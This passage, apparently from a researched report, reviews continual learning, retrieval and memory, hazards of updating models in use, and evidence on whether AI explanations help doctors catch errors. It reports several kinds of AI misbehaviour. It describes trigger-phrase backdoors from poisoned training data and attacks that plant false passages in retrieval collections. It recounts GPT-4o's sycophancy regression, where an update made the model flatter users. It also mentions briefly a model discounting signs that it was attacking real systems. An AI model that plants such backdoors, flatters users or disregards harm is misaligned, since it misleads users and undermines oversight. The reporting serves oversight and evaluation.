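L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

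L_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of number i after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how sharply the old task's predictions would change if that number moved. Suppose the old task works best when a number is 2, and the new task's error is (θ − 5)². If the old task depends heavily on the number, so that λF is 9, training settles at 2.3, whereas if λF is 0.1, it settles at 4.7.

Elastic weight consolidation trains a network on a new task while penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It needs labelled examples of the new task but no records from earlier patients, which helps where privacy rules forbid keeping them. In the original tests, one network learned ten Atari games in turn, although it played them less well than ten separate networks. The penalty is accurate only while the weights stay close to their old values, and each further task leaves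 fewer weights free to change.

Periodically resetting the network is cruder than using a penalty, but it can work better. EATA, a test-time method, uses a penalty of the same kind to protect what the network learned in training. *RDumb* (2023) replaced the penalty with periodic resets to the network's original state. It beat EATA in seven of nine comparisons, by 4.5 percentage points on average, and lost the other two by 0.25 points. These tests measured accuracy during long streams of corrupted images, not the retention of separate skills. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply after every reset. In a hospital, patients who arrived just after a reset would get the unadapted model.

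DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme funded many approaches to reducing forgetting, in environments that called for different strategies. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) describes how the programme's evaluators put each system through sequences of tasks over repeated "lifetimes". They wanted to identify each system's strengths and weaknesses rather than pick a winner, so they gave no single figure for how much the programme reduced forgetting.

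SAIL-ON, another DARPA programme, produced clearer numbers on a narrower problem. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), one group of teams generated novelties and another built agents to detect, characterise and accommodate them. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), an agent played runs of 100 games of Monopoly against three standard opponents. At some point in each run, the evaluators made a change to the game that lasted for the rest of the run. Without any change, the agent won 76 per cent of games.

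For one type of novelty, the Monopoly agent's win rate fell from 71 to 65 to 29 per cent as the evaluators made the changes harder. Four equal players would win 25 per cent each, so at the hardest level the agent had lost nearly all its advantage. For another type, its win rate rose from 75 to 78 to 82 per cent as difficulty increased, although its accuracy at detecting the change was only 52 per cent at the easiest level and 32 per cent at the others. An agent can evidently miss a change and still do well if its old strategy keeps working. Feedback also comes quickly in Monopoly, whereas checking a model's predictions of five-year survival would take years.

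### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is when a language model learns a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples change the model's activations only for that conversation, and its weights stay the same, so it doesn't need safeguards against forgetting what it learned earlier.

Launchbury expected this ability to come from systems more like Bayesian Program Learning, the handwriting method that Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published in 2015. It represents a written character as a small program ψ that draws it: how many strokes, what shape, and where they join. Given one picture of an unfamiliar character, it searches for programs with a high value of

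P(ψ | picture) ∝ P(picture | ψ) · P(ψ).

The first factor on the right is how likely the program is to produce that picture. The second is how plausible the program is as a way of writing, which the method learned from recorded pen strokes in 30 alphabets. Given one example of each of 20 new characters, the method matched further examples to them with an error rate of 3.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for people.

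Language models can learn from few examples without a built-in account of how the examples arise. ARC-AGI-1 tests this kind of learning with coloured-grid puzzles that each come with only a few worked examples. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020, GPT-4o solved 5 per cent in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent at the end of that year. OpenAI had trained o3 partly on the public puzzles, just as Bayesian Program Learning had been trained on 30 alphabets. Both systems need only a few examples because they have already learned a great deal about similar tasks.

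Bayesian Program Learning handles only written characters, but a person can look at the strokes it inferred and see why it classified a scrawl as a nine. A language model can take on almost any task that fits in a prompt, but nobody can read off the rule it inferred. This is evidence against part of DARPA's conjecture, since a model can adapt to a new task from a few examples without being able to explain itself.

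In-context learning also works on tables. A hospital could give a tabular foundation model records and outcomes from its own recent patients, although these patients have to resemble future ones.

Examples in a prompt can mislead a model as well as inform it. Tony Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that reordering four examples moved GPT-3's accuracy at judging film reviews from 54 to 93 per cent. Newer models also respond to irrelevant parts of a prompt, as Young's 2026 tests showed when a professor's supposed opinion changed their answers. They can also discount relevant parts, as Claude Mythos 5 did with signs that it was attacking real systems.

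### Retrieval and memory

A prompt can't hold a hospital's entire library of guidelines. In retrieval, software divides the guidelines into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. It converts the question the same way, then adds the passages with the most similar lists to the prompt.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues tested in 2020 whether replacing the documents could keep a model up to date. They asked who held political offices that had changed hands between 2016 and 2018, and gave the same model a copy of Wikipedia from one year or the other:

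| | 2016 Wikipedia | 2018 Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Office-holders in 2016 | 70% correct | 12% correct |
| Office-holders in 2018 | 4% correct | 68% correct |

So the model could adapt to a two-year change without any training. But it was nearly always wrong when given documents from the wrong year. A hospital that forgets to remove a withdrawn guideline would have the same problem. Retrieval may also miss the relevant passage, and a passage about treating sepsis does not improve a model's ability to recognise sepsis.

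An agent, a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, can record what went wrong after a failed attempt, and software then adds the note to later prompts. Noah Shinn and colleagues (2023) built an agent of this kind that eventually completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agent retried the same tasks and learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones. Without reliable feedback, an agent can store a wrong lesson and apply it repeatedly.

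### Hazards of updating in use

Any system that learns from its inputs gives other people some control over what it learns. Twitter users made Microsoft's chatbot Tay offensive in less than a day. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that just 250 planted documents in the training data made language models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is easy to notice and fairly harmless, and the study does not show that more dangerous behaviour is as easy to plant.

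Retrieval is also vulnerable to attack. Wei Zou and colleagues (2024) added five false passages per question to a collection of millions, and the model gave the attackers' answer about 90 per cent of the time. A hospital that finds a false passage can delete it, but removing the effect of bad training data usually means going back to an earlier version of the model.

Even without an attacker, a system's own outputs can make its future training data misleading. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with a certain warning sign die under usual care, and that a model alerts doctors to anyone with a risk above 8 per cent. The doctors treat these patients early, and their death rate falls to 5 per cent. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model will estimate their risk at 5 per cent, below the alert threshold, and stop raising the alarm. Doctors then stop treating these patients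 early, and the death rate returns to 10 per cent. The pneumonia models learned their asthma rule in the same way, except that here the model itself prompted the treatment that lowered the death rate. To prevent this, the hospital has to record which patients received early treatment because of an alarm and account for that when it retrains the model.

Lenders never find out whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects a group of them never receives the data that would correct it. Some lenders could collect this data by approving a small random sample of the people they would otherwise reject, but a hospital can't withhold treatment at random from patients it believes are in danger.

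An update can also raise a system's overall accuracy while introducing errors in cases the old version got right. If the old version gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong and the new one gets 400 wrong, the new one may have fixed 250 errors and introduced 150. Total accuracy does not show the 150 new errors, and a doctor who relied on the old version in those cases has no warning. Developers can find these errors by running both versions on the same cases with known answers and examining every case that went from right to wrong, particularly if many belong to one group.

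OpenAI missed a regression of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update added, among other changes, a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model began to flatter people and endorse bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its standard evaluations had looked good but did not measure flattery, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results.

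Systems that adapt through prompts, retrieval or memory need the same comparison even though their weights never change. A new guideline in the document collection can alter answers to questions that seem unrelated to it, and an agent's notes accumulate with every task. A hospital that tests only when the supplier releases a new model would miss both kinds of change. To catch these changes and be able to undo them, it would have to save the documents and notes along with the model's version number, rerun its known cases when any of the three changes, and be able to restore the earlier versions together.

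## Whether explanations make decisions more accurate

Some wrong outputs will reach doctors no matter how carefully a hospital tests and updates its model. Advocates of explanations assume that doctors will catch more of these errors if they can see the reasons for each output. Many experiments have tested explained AI, but most measure how often people decide correctly rather than how many of the AI's errors they catch.

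### Accuracy and caught errors

Suppose an AI system advises people on 100 choices between two options, and 80 of its recommendations are right. Suppose also that adding explanations raises the share of right recommendations people accept from 90 to 95 per cent, but lowers the share of wrong ones they override from 40 to 30 per cent.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 72 | 76 |
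| Wrong advice overridden (out of 20) | 8 | 6 |
| Right decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 82 |

If all errors are equally serious, the explanations leave patients as a whole slightly better off. But they weaken the check for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the system's mistakes, because 14 errors get through instead of 12. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would miss this and report that the explanations worked. A doctor who accepted all the advice without reading it would score 80, the same as the people without explanations, while catching no errors.

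In symbols, let a be the share of the system's advice that is right, r the share of right advice that people accept, and o the share of wrong advice that they override. The accuracy of their decisions is then

a·r + (1 − a)·o.

Appropriate reliance means that both r and o are high, and overreliance means that o is low. People improve on the system's own accuracy only if

(1 − a)·o > a·(1 − r),

which means that they correct more errors than they introduce by rejecting right advice. Suppose a doctor rejects 5 per cent of the right advice. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, she has to catch more than 20 per cent of its errors to do better than the system alone. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she has to catch more than 95 per cent of them. Complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, therefore becomes harder to achieve as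 AI improves. It is also harder with more than two options, since a doctor can reject a wrong diagnosis and still not find the right one.

An experiment that compares people given AI advice and an explanation with people given neither can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers have to give another group the same advice without the explanation.

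### Pooled results

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. Meta-analyses of this kind make different tasks comparable by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People who had AI with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 better than people who had AI without explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). On a task where the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, AI with explanations would add about five right answers in 100 compared with no AI, but less than one compared with AI without explanations.

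Even that small advantage may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment began. The average benefit of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit was 0.07, with an interval of −0.01 to 0.15, which includes zero. An earlier and much smaller meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found that explanations had no effect beyond that of the AI's predictions.

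The type of explanation made no reliable difference. Attributions had an average benefit of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the intervals overlap widely. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, so the same type could help with one decision and distract from another.

These averages measure how often people made correct decisions, not how often they caught errors. An average near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that explanations made them accept more of both the right and the wrong advice and the two effects cancelled out. Most of the explanations were post hoc, so the result provides little evidence about models that people can read directly.

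### Together against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested for complementary performance, which they call synergy. They combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations, displays of the AI's confidence and the type of participant made no significant difference.

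On average, decisions in these experiments would have been more accurate if the task had been left entirely to the person or entirely to the AI, whichever was more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this option does not always exist. If the law or medical ethics requires a doctor to decide, the relevant comparison is with the doctor working alone, and in the experiments people did a good deal better with AI than without it.

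The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people. Where the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks:

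| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's advice on it. If so, someone overseeing a system much better than she is at a task will have trouble spotting its mistakes. AI has overtaken people at many more tasks since mid-2023, so losses like the one on hotel reviews have probably become more common.

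Explanations might be more likely to produce complementary performance when the person and the AI are about equally good, because each can then correct some of the other's mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews were favourable and answered questions from an American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, as in the example where accuracy rose from 80 to 82.

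### Learning how the decisions turned out

A radiologist who later sees the biopsy results can learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong outputs. Participants in experiments rarely get that chance. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers Vaccaro and colleagues collected. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which decisions were right. Only ten of the 74 studies told participants the correct answers as they went along.

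Berger and colleagues compared the combination of person and AI with the better of the two alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues had done. When people had explanations but did not learn the outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse (interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they also learned the outcomes, it did 0.30 better, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, learning the outcomes made no clear difference.

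This evidence is correlational. No study told some participants the outcomes and withheld them from others, so the studies that provided outcomes may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same, but this can't rule out differences that nobody recorded. The favourable figure comes from only 24 of the 370 results. The figure of −0.31 compares people who received explained advice with the better of the person and the AI working alone. It doesn't compare them with people who received the same advice unexplained, so it doesn't show that explanations made decisions worse.

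If the pattern is causal, it is only partly encouraging for high-stakes settings, because an emergency doctor, for example, may never hear what happened to a patient she sent home. A hospital could instead let doctors practise with the system on past cases with known outcomes. They would learn what the system's explanations look like when it is wrong, but would need to practise again after each update.

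### Radiologists, dermatologists and neurosurgeons

Many participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. Medical specialists know far more about the cases, so they might be better at noticing when an explanation makes no sense.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not remove the model's mistakes from the output.

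| | Diagnosis alone | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's diagnosis right | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnoses accepted | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses accepted | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases where the accompanying text was correct and cases where it contained errors. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

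Radiologists who read the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the diagnosis alone, a much larger benefit than the pooled studies would suggest. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, because people who saw the list accepted most of the wrong diagnoses at the top of it. The comparison with the diagnosis alone doesn't support it, because radiologists who read the reasoning accepted correct diagnoses more often but wrong ones about as often.

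Radiologists who saw the reasoning also had more correct diagnoses to accept, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its own accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. That could explain much of the 7.2-point difference. Spitzer and colleagues tried to adjust for this in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with the reasoning. When the analysis included only patients for whom the model was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0 per cent with the reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone. That difference was no longer significant, but the analysis had fewer cases and could have missed a real effect. There was no complementary performance, since the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

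Dermatologists gained less in an experiment whose explanations used terms from their own field. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) trained a system on explanations written by dermatologists. The system named a feature that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and marked where it appeared. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with only the system's verdict and later with the explanation as well. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and moles equally, rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent.

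The improvement was less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four of them did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The improvement was statistically significant for the whole group but not for the 25 who took part under more controlled conditions, though 25 people may be too few to show an effect this small.

The order of the phases is a bigger problem. Everyone saw the images without explanations first, so practice or a second look may account for some of the improvement. Chanda and colleagues think memory is an unlikely cause, because radiology studies suggest that doctors seldom recognise medical images they have seen before. But dermatologists can improve with practice without remembering any particular mole. If half the group had started with the explanations, the researchers could have separated the effect of the explanations from the effect of the order.

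Some of the gain may also have come from dermatologists agreeing with the system more often. In the 753 readings for which Chanda and colleagues compared eye movements, dermatologists disagreed with the system 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. The system was right about 86.5 per cent of the time on the collection the images came from, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise a dermatologist's accuracy even if she caught no more of its errors.

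Heat maps did almost nothing for neurosurgeons in a study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. Thirty-five neurosurgeons and trainees looked at brain scans and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind, or a lower-grade tumour. For each of 25 scans, the steps were:

1. The doctor gave her own judgement.
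2. She saw the AI's answer and could change hers.
3. She saw a heat map for the AI's answer and could change hers again.

Average accuracy was 82.5 per cent at the first step, 87.7 at the second and 88.5 at the third. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The AI alone scored 88.0 per cent.

Poor heat maps are probably not the whole reason, because Jin and colleagues had tested 16 methods and chosen the one that most faithfully reflected the model. They concluded that the maps showed which parts of the image influenced the AI but gave no reason that doctors could check against their medical knowledge. The doctors changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI, so their decisions moved closer to the AI's, including its errors.

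The design also gave the heat map little chance to help. The doctor had already judged each scan twice before the heat map appeared. The AI was wrong about only three of the 25 scans, so each doctor had at most three chances to use a heat map to catch an error. Many experiments have this weakness, because a system good enough to be worth testing makes few mistakes, and those mistakes provide most of the evidence about how well people oversee it.

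Comparing the dermatologists with the neurosurgeons suggests that doctors benefit more from explanations in medical terms than from heat maps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies. In several of them, explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective measures. Attributions, which include most heat maps, more often improved opinions, and their effect on decisions was less clear. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile", and Haag's pooled figures showed no reliable difference between types of explanation. The hypothesis is reasonable to test, but the evidence does not yet justify choosing a system on that basis.

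### Lessons from DARPA's programme

By July 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme had run studies with about 12,700 participants, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example online. Turek's slides from that month, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, list the main lessons. Users preferred AI that explained its decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and especially valuable in unusual cases.

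The lesson about wrong outputs matters most for oversight and is the hardest to reconcile with other results. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations increased the acceptance of wrong advice, and the radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning did not catch a larger share of errors than those who saw only the diagnosis. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake. DARPA's teams tested many kinds of explanation on many tasks, so some may well have helped people catch errors. But the slides give no figures for this lesson, so it is hard to know how large or common the benefit was.

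Users' preference for explanations is poor evidence that they decide better with them. The radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues rated all three formats about equally helpful, though one format led people to accept most of the wrong diagnoses. Being able to predict a system's answers is not enough to ensure accurate decisions either. In one of DARPA's studies, radiologists saw examples that explained why a system had or had not diagnosed a collapsed lung. They then predicted the system's answer more accurately than they judged whether the patient had the condition.

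Some of the programme's more concrete gains came from using explanations to improve or inspect a model before anyone relied on it. A method called Guided Zoom compares the parts of a picture that a classifier used with the evidence it used in training, and corrects the classifier's answer if the two don't match. This raised accuracy on photographs of birds from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent, with no user involved. Turek also reports that people with an explanation tool were better than the automated systems of September 2020 at detecting classifiers that an attacker had tampered with. Developers inspecting a suspicious model can take more time over it than a radiologist can spend on each of a day's scans.

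### A trial with patients

Even if explanations make diagnoses more accurate, patients benefit only if their treatment improves. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI advice in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if it found a problem. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a yellow alert about the fast heart rate of a baby who seemed to have a cold. The officer listened to the baby's chest and heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed.

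Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated diagnoses and treatment plans higher when officers had the tool. Better record-keeping may explain part of the difference, because the tool commented on officers' notes and the reviewers graded those notes. Among 1,000 red alerts, the reviewers rated 92 per cent of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The reviewers considered the officer's decision whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72 per cent of cases. In these clinics, underuse of good advice seems to have been a bigger problem than overreliance.

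The trial did not show that patients did better with the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. Failures included outcomes such as persistent symptoms and death. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

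The trial compared AI advice with no AI, so it can't isolate the effect of explanations. A trial that could would have to give some officers the same alerts without the reasons. The difference between those groups would probably be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many patients. If the reasons contributed half of the tool's benefit, the trial would need more than half a million patients to detect it.

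## Why explanations often raise acceptance instead of scrutiny

A radiologist who uses an explanation to catch an AI's error has to read the explanation, compare it with the scan, notice that the two don't fit, and find a better diagnosis, but can accept the AI's answer without doing any of this. In Gagan Bansal's experiment, explanations made people accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so many of them probably skipped at least one of these steps.

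### Unread explanations

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident how little participants read the explanations they were given. People recruited online predicted which university students would drop out, saw the AI's prediction with or without an explanation, and could then change their own. To identify anyone who wasn't taking the task seriously, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 per cent missed the instruction.

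These people had all passed an ordinary attention check, so they were not careless in general, and participants' accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent after they saw the AI's predictions. But in 44.8 per cent of cases participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. They also made their final decision in about half the time when the AI agreed with their first answer. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where everyone had already agreed with the AI, so the 87 per cent figure is probably too high for explanations that contradict the reader. Even so, a doctor who has made the same mistake as the AI has little reason to read the explanation, which may be the only warning.

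Reading for longer did not reliably help. Compared with no explanation, highlighting the relevant data roughly doubled the time people took, and a written explanation quadrupled it. When the AI gave a written explanation and disagreed with participants who had no experience of AI, they switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time if it was right and 73 per cent if it was wrong. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51 and 37 per cent. These subgroups are small, the analysis was unplanned, and the experienced group may simply have been more sceptical.

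### Explanations as a sign of competence

People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, without judging the explanation's content. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to each judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations.

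| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Right decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. People made more correct decisions because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, not because they caught more of its errors. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75 per cent. If the AI had been less accurate than the people it advised, the same rise in agreement could have made their decisions worse.

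The experiment also tested a different kind of transparency by showing some participants two further verdicts from the AI, one based only on the car's photographs and one only on its specifications. When these two agreed, displaying them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and reduced overriding of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. When they disagreed, displaying them made almost no difference. Yet agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, because the researchers had set the AI's accuracy at 75 per cent whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same language model, so they could easily share a mistake. A doctor who sees that a system reached the same diagnosis from the scan and from the notes could likewise mistake the two results for independent opinions.

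Written explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students chose the missing panel in abstract visual patterns. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation. After they saw the AI's answer, their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, while their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81 but their accuracy was no better, at 48.8 per cent.

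Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. When the explanation was persuasive, people took longer to decide and fewer of them did better than the AI alone.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, reject the view that overreliance is an unavoidable bias. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain. A simple version of this account is that a person checks when

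e · d · L > c,

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal and correct the error, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of checking. Suppose the advice is wrong 20 per cent of the time, an error costs 50 cents, and checking always finds it. Checking is then worth up to 10 cents of effort. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, checking is worth 1 cent, though each remaining error costs as much as before. An explanation makes checking more attractive if it raises d or lowers c.

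Five experiments with 731 people tested this account using mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which was reachable. An AI named an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could catch the error.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not on small mazes, which people could easily solve alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction on medium-sized mazes too, but found none. They then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the path with written directions such as "left, up, right". With these directions, people accepted more wrong answers than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. This counts against the idea that the mere presence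 of an explanation always raises trust.

They also made the explanation easier to use by turning the path blue once it had crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

The evidence is good for mazes, but the explanations in those studies were unusually helpful because the researchers designed them to reveal every error. When a real model explains a wrong diagnosis, the explanation may look as sensible as one for a right diagnosis, so d could be close to zero. In a hospital, the doctor also spends the time checking the explanation, while the patient suffers most of the harm from an error.

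### Whether the answer can be checked

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A large maze is hard to solve, but checking a path already drawn through it is easy. Similarly, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence to that effect in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance.

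Most explanations don't make an AI's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that wrongly labels a film review as favourable and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may well have produced the label, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person can only discover this by reading the whole review, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

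Faithfulness therefore matters less for a single decision than much of the research on explanation methods assumes. A reader can use a justification that the AI made up after reaching its answer, provided they can confirm it, but may get no help from a perfectly accurate list of the model's weights. Developers looking for faults still need faithful explanations, and Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding individual cases.

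Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three of the other 24, but in those three they did just as well with the AI's answers and confidence scores and no explanations. The pattern is striking, but the test is weak because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known.

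Verification can also be partial. If an AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, a person can tell that the path is wrong, but not whether the maze has a solution. Many high-stakes decisions can't be fully verified at the time they have to be made. Nobody can check today whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, however good the explanation is.

The effort and verifiability accounts have the same implications for mazes but different ones for heat maps. If the obstacle is the effort of studying the maps, a hospital could give neurosurgeons more time or a stronger incentive to do so. But extra study won't help if the maps can't be used to verify the diagnosis, because a highlighted tumour looks the same whether or not the diagnosis is right. The negligible benefit that Jin and colleagues found fits the verifiability account better, but it doesn't settle the question because their study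 design gave the maps too little chance to help.

The later experiments by Cohen and colleagues give mixed support to the verifiability account. Students solved the visual puzzles in one experiment and answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test in the other. The AI was right on six of the ten items in each. An error counted as caught only if the participant also found the right answer.

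| Shown with the AI's answer | Puzzles: right answers accepted | Puzzles: errors caught | Law test: right answers accepted | Law test: errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

On the puzzles, people who saw fluent explanations caught 13 of 80 errors, and those who saw probabilities caught 30. But each group had only 20 people, and the comparison across all the types of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen and colleagues titled the first version of the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and claimed in it that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance. They dropped that claim when they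 revised the paper in August 2026.

On the law test, people who saw explanations did best, answering correctly 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the AI's answer. This may be because readers can compare a written explanation directly with a written argument, but to check a visual pattern they have to translate the explanation back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues offer this only as a possibility, because the model and the quality of the explanations also differed between the experiments.

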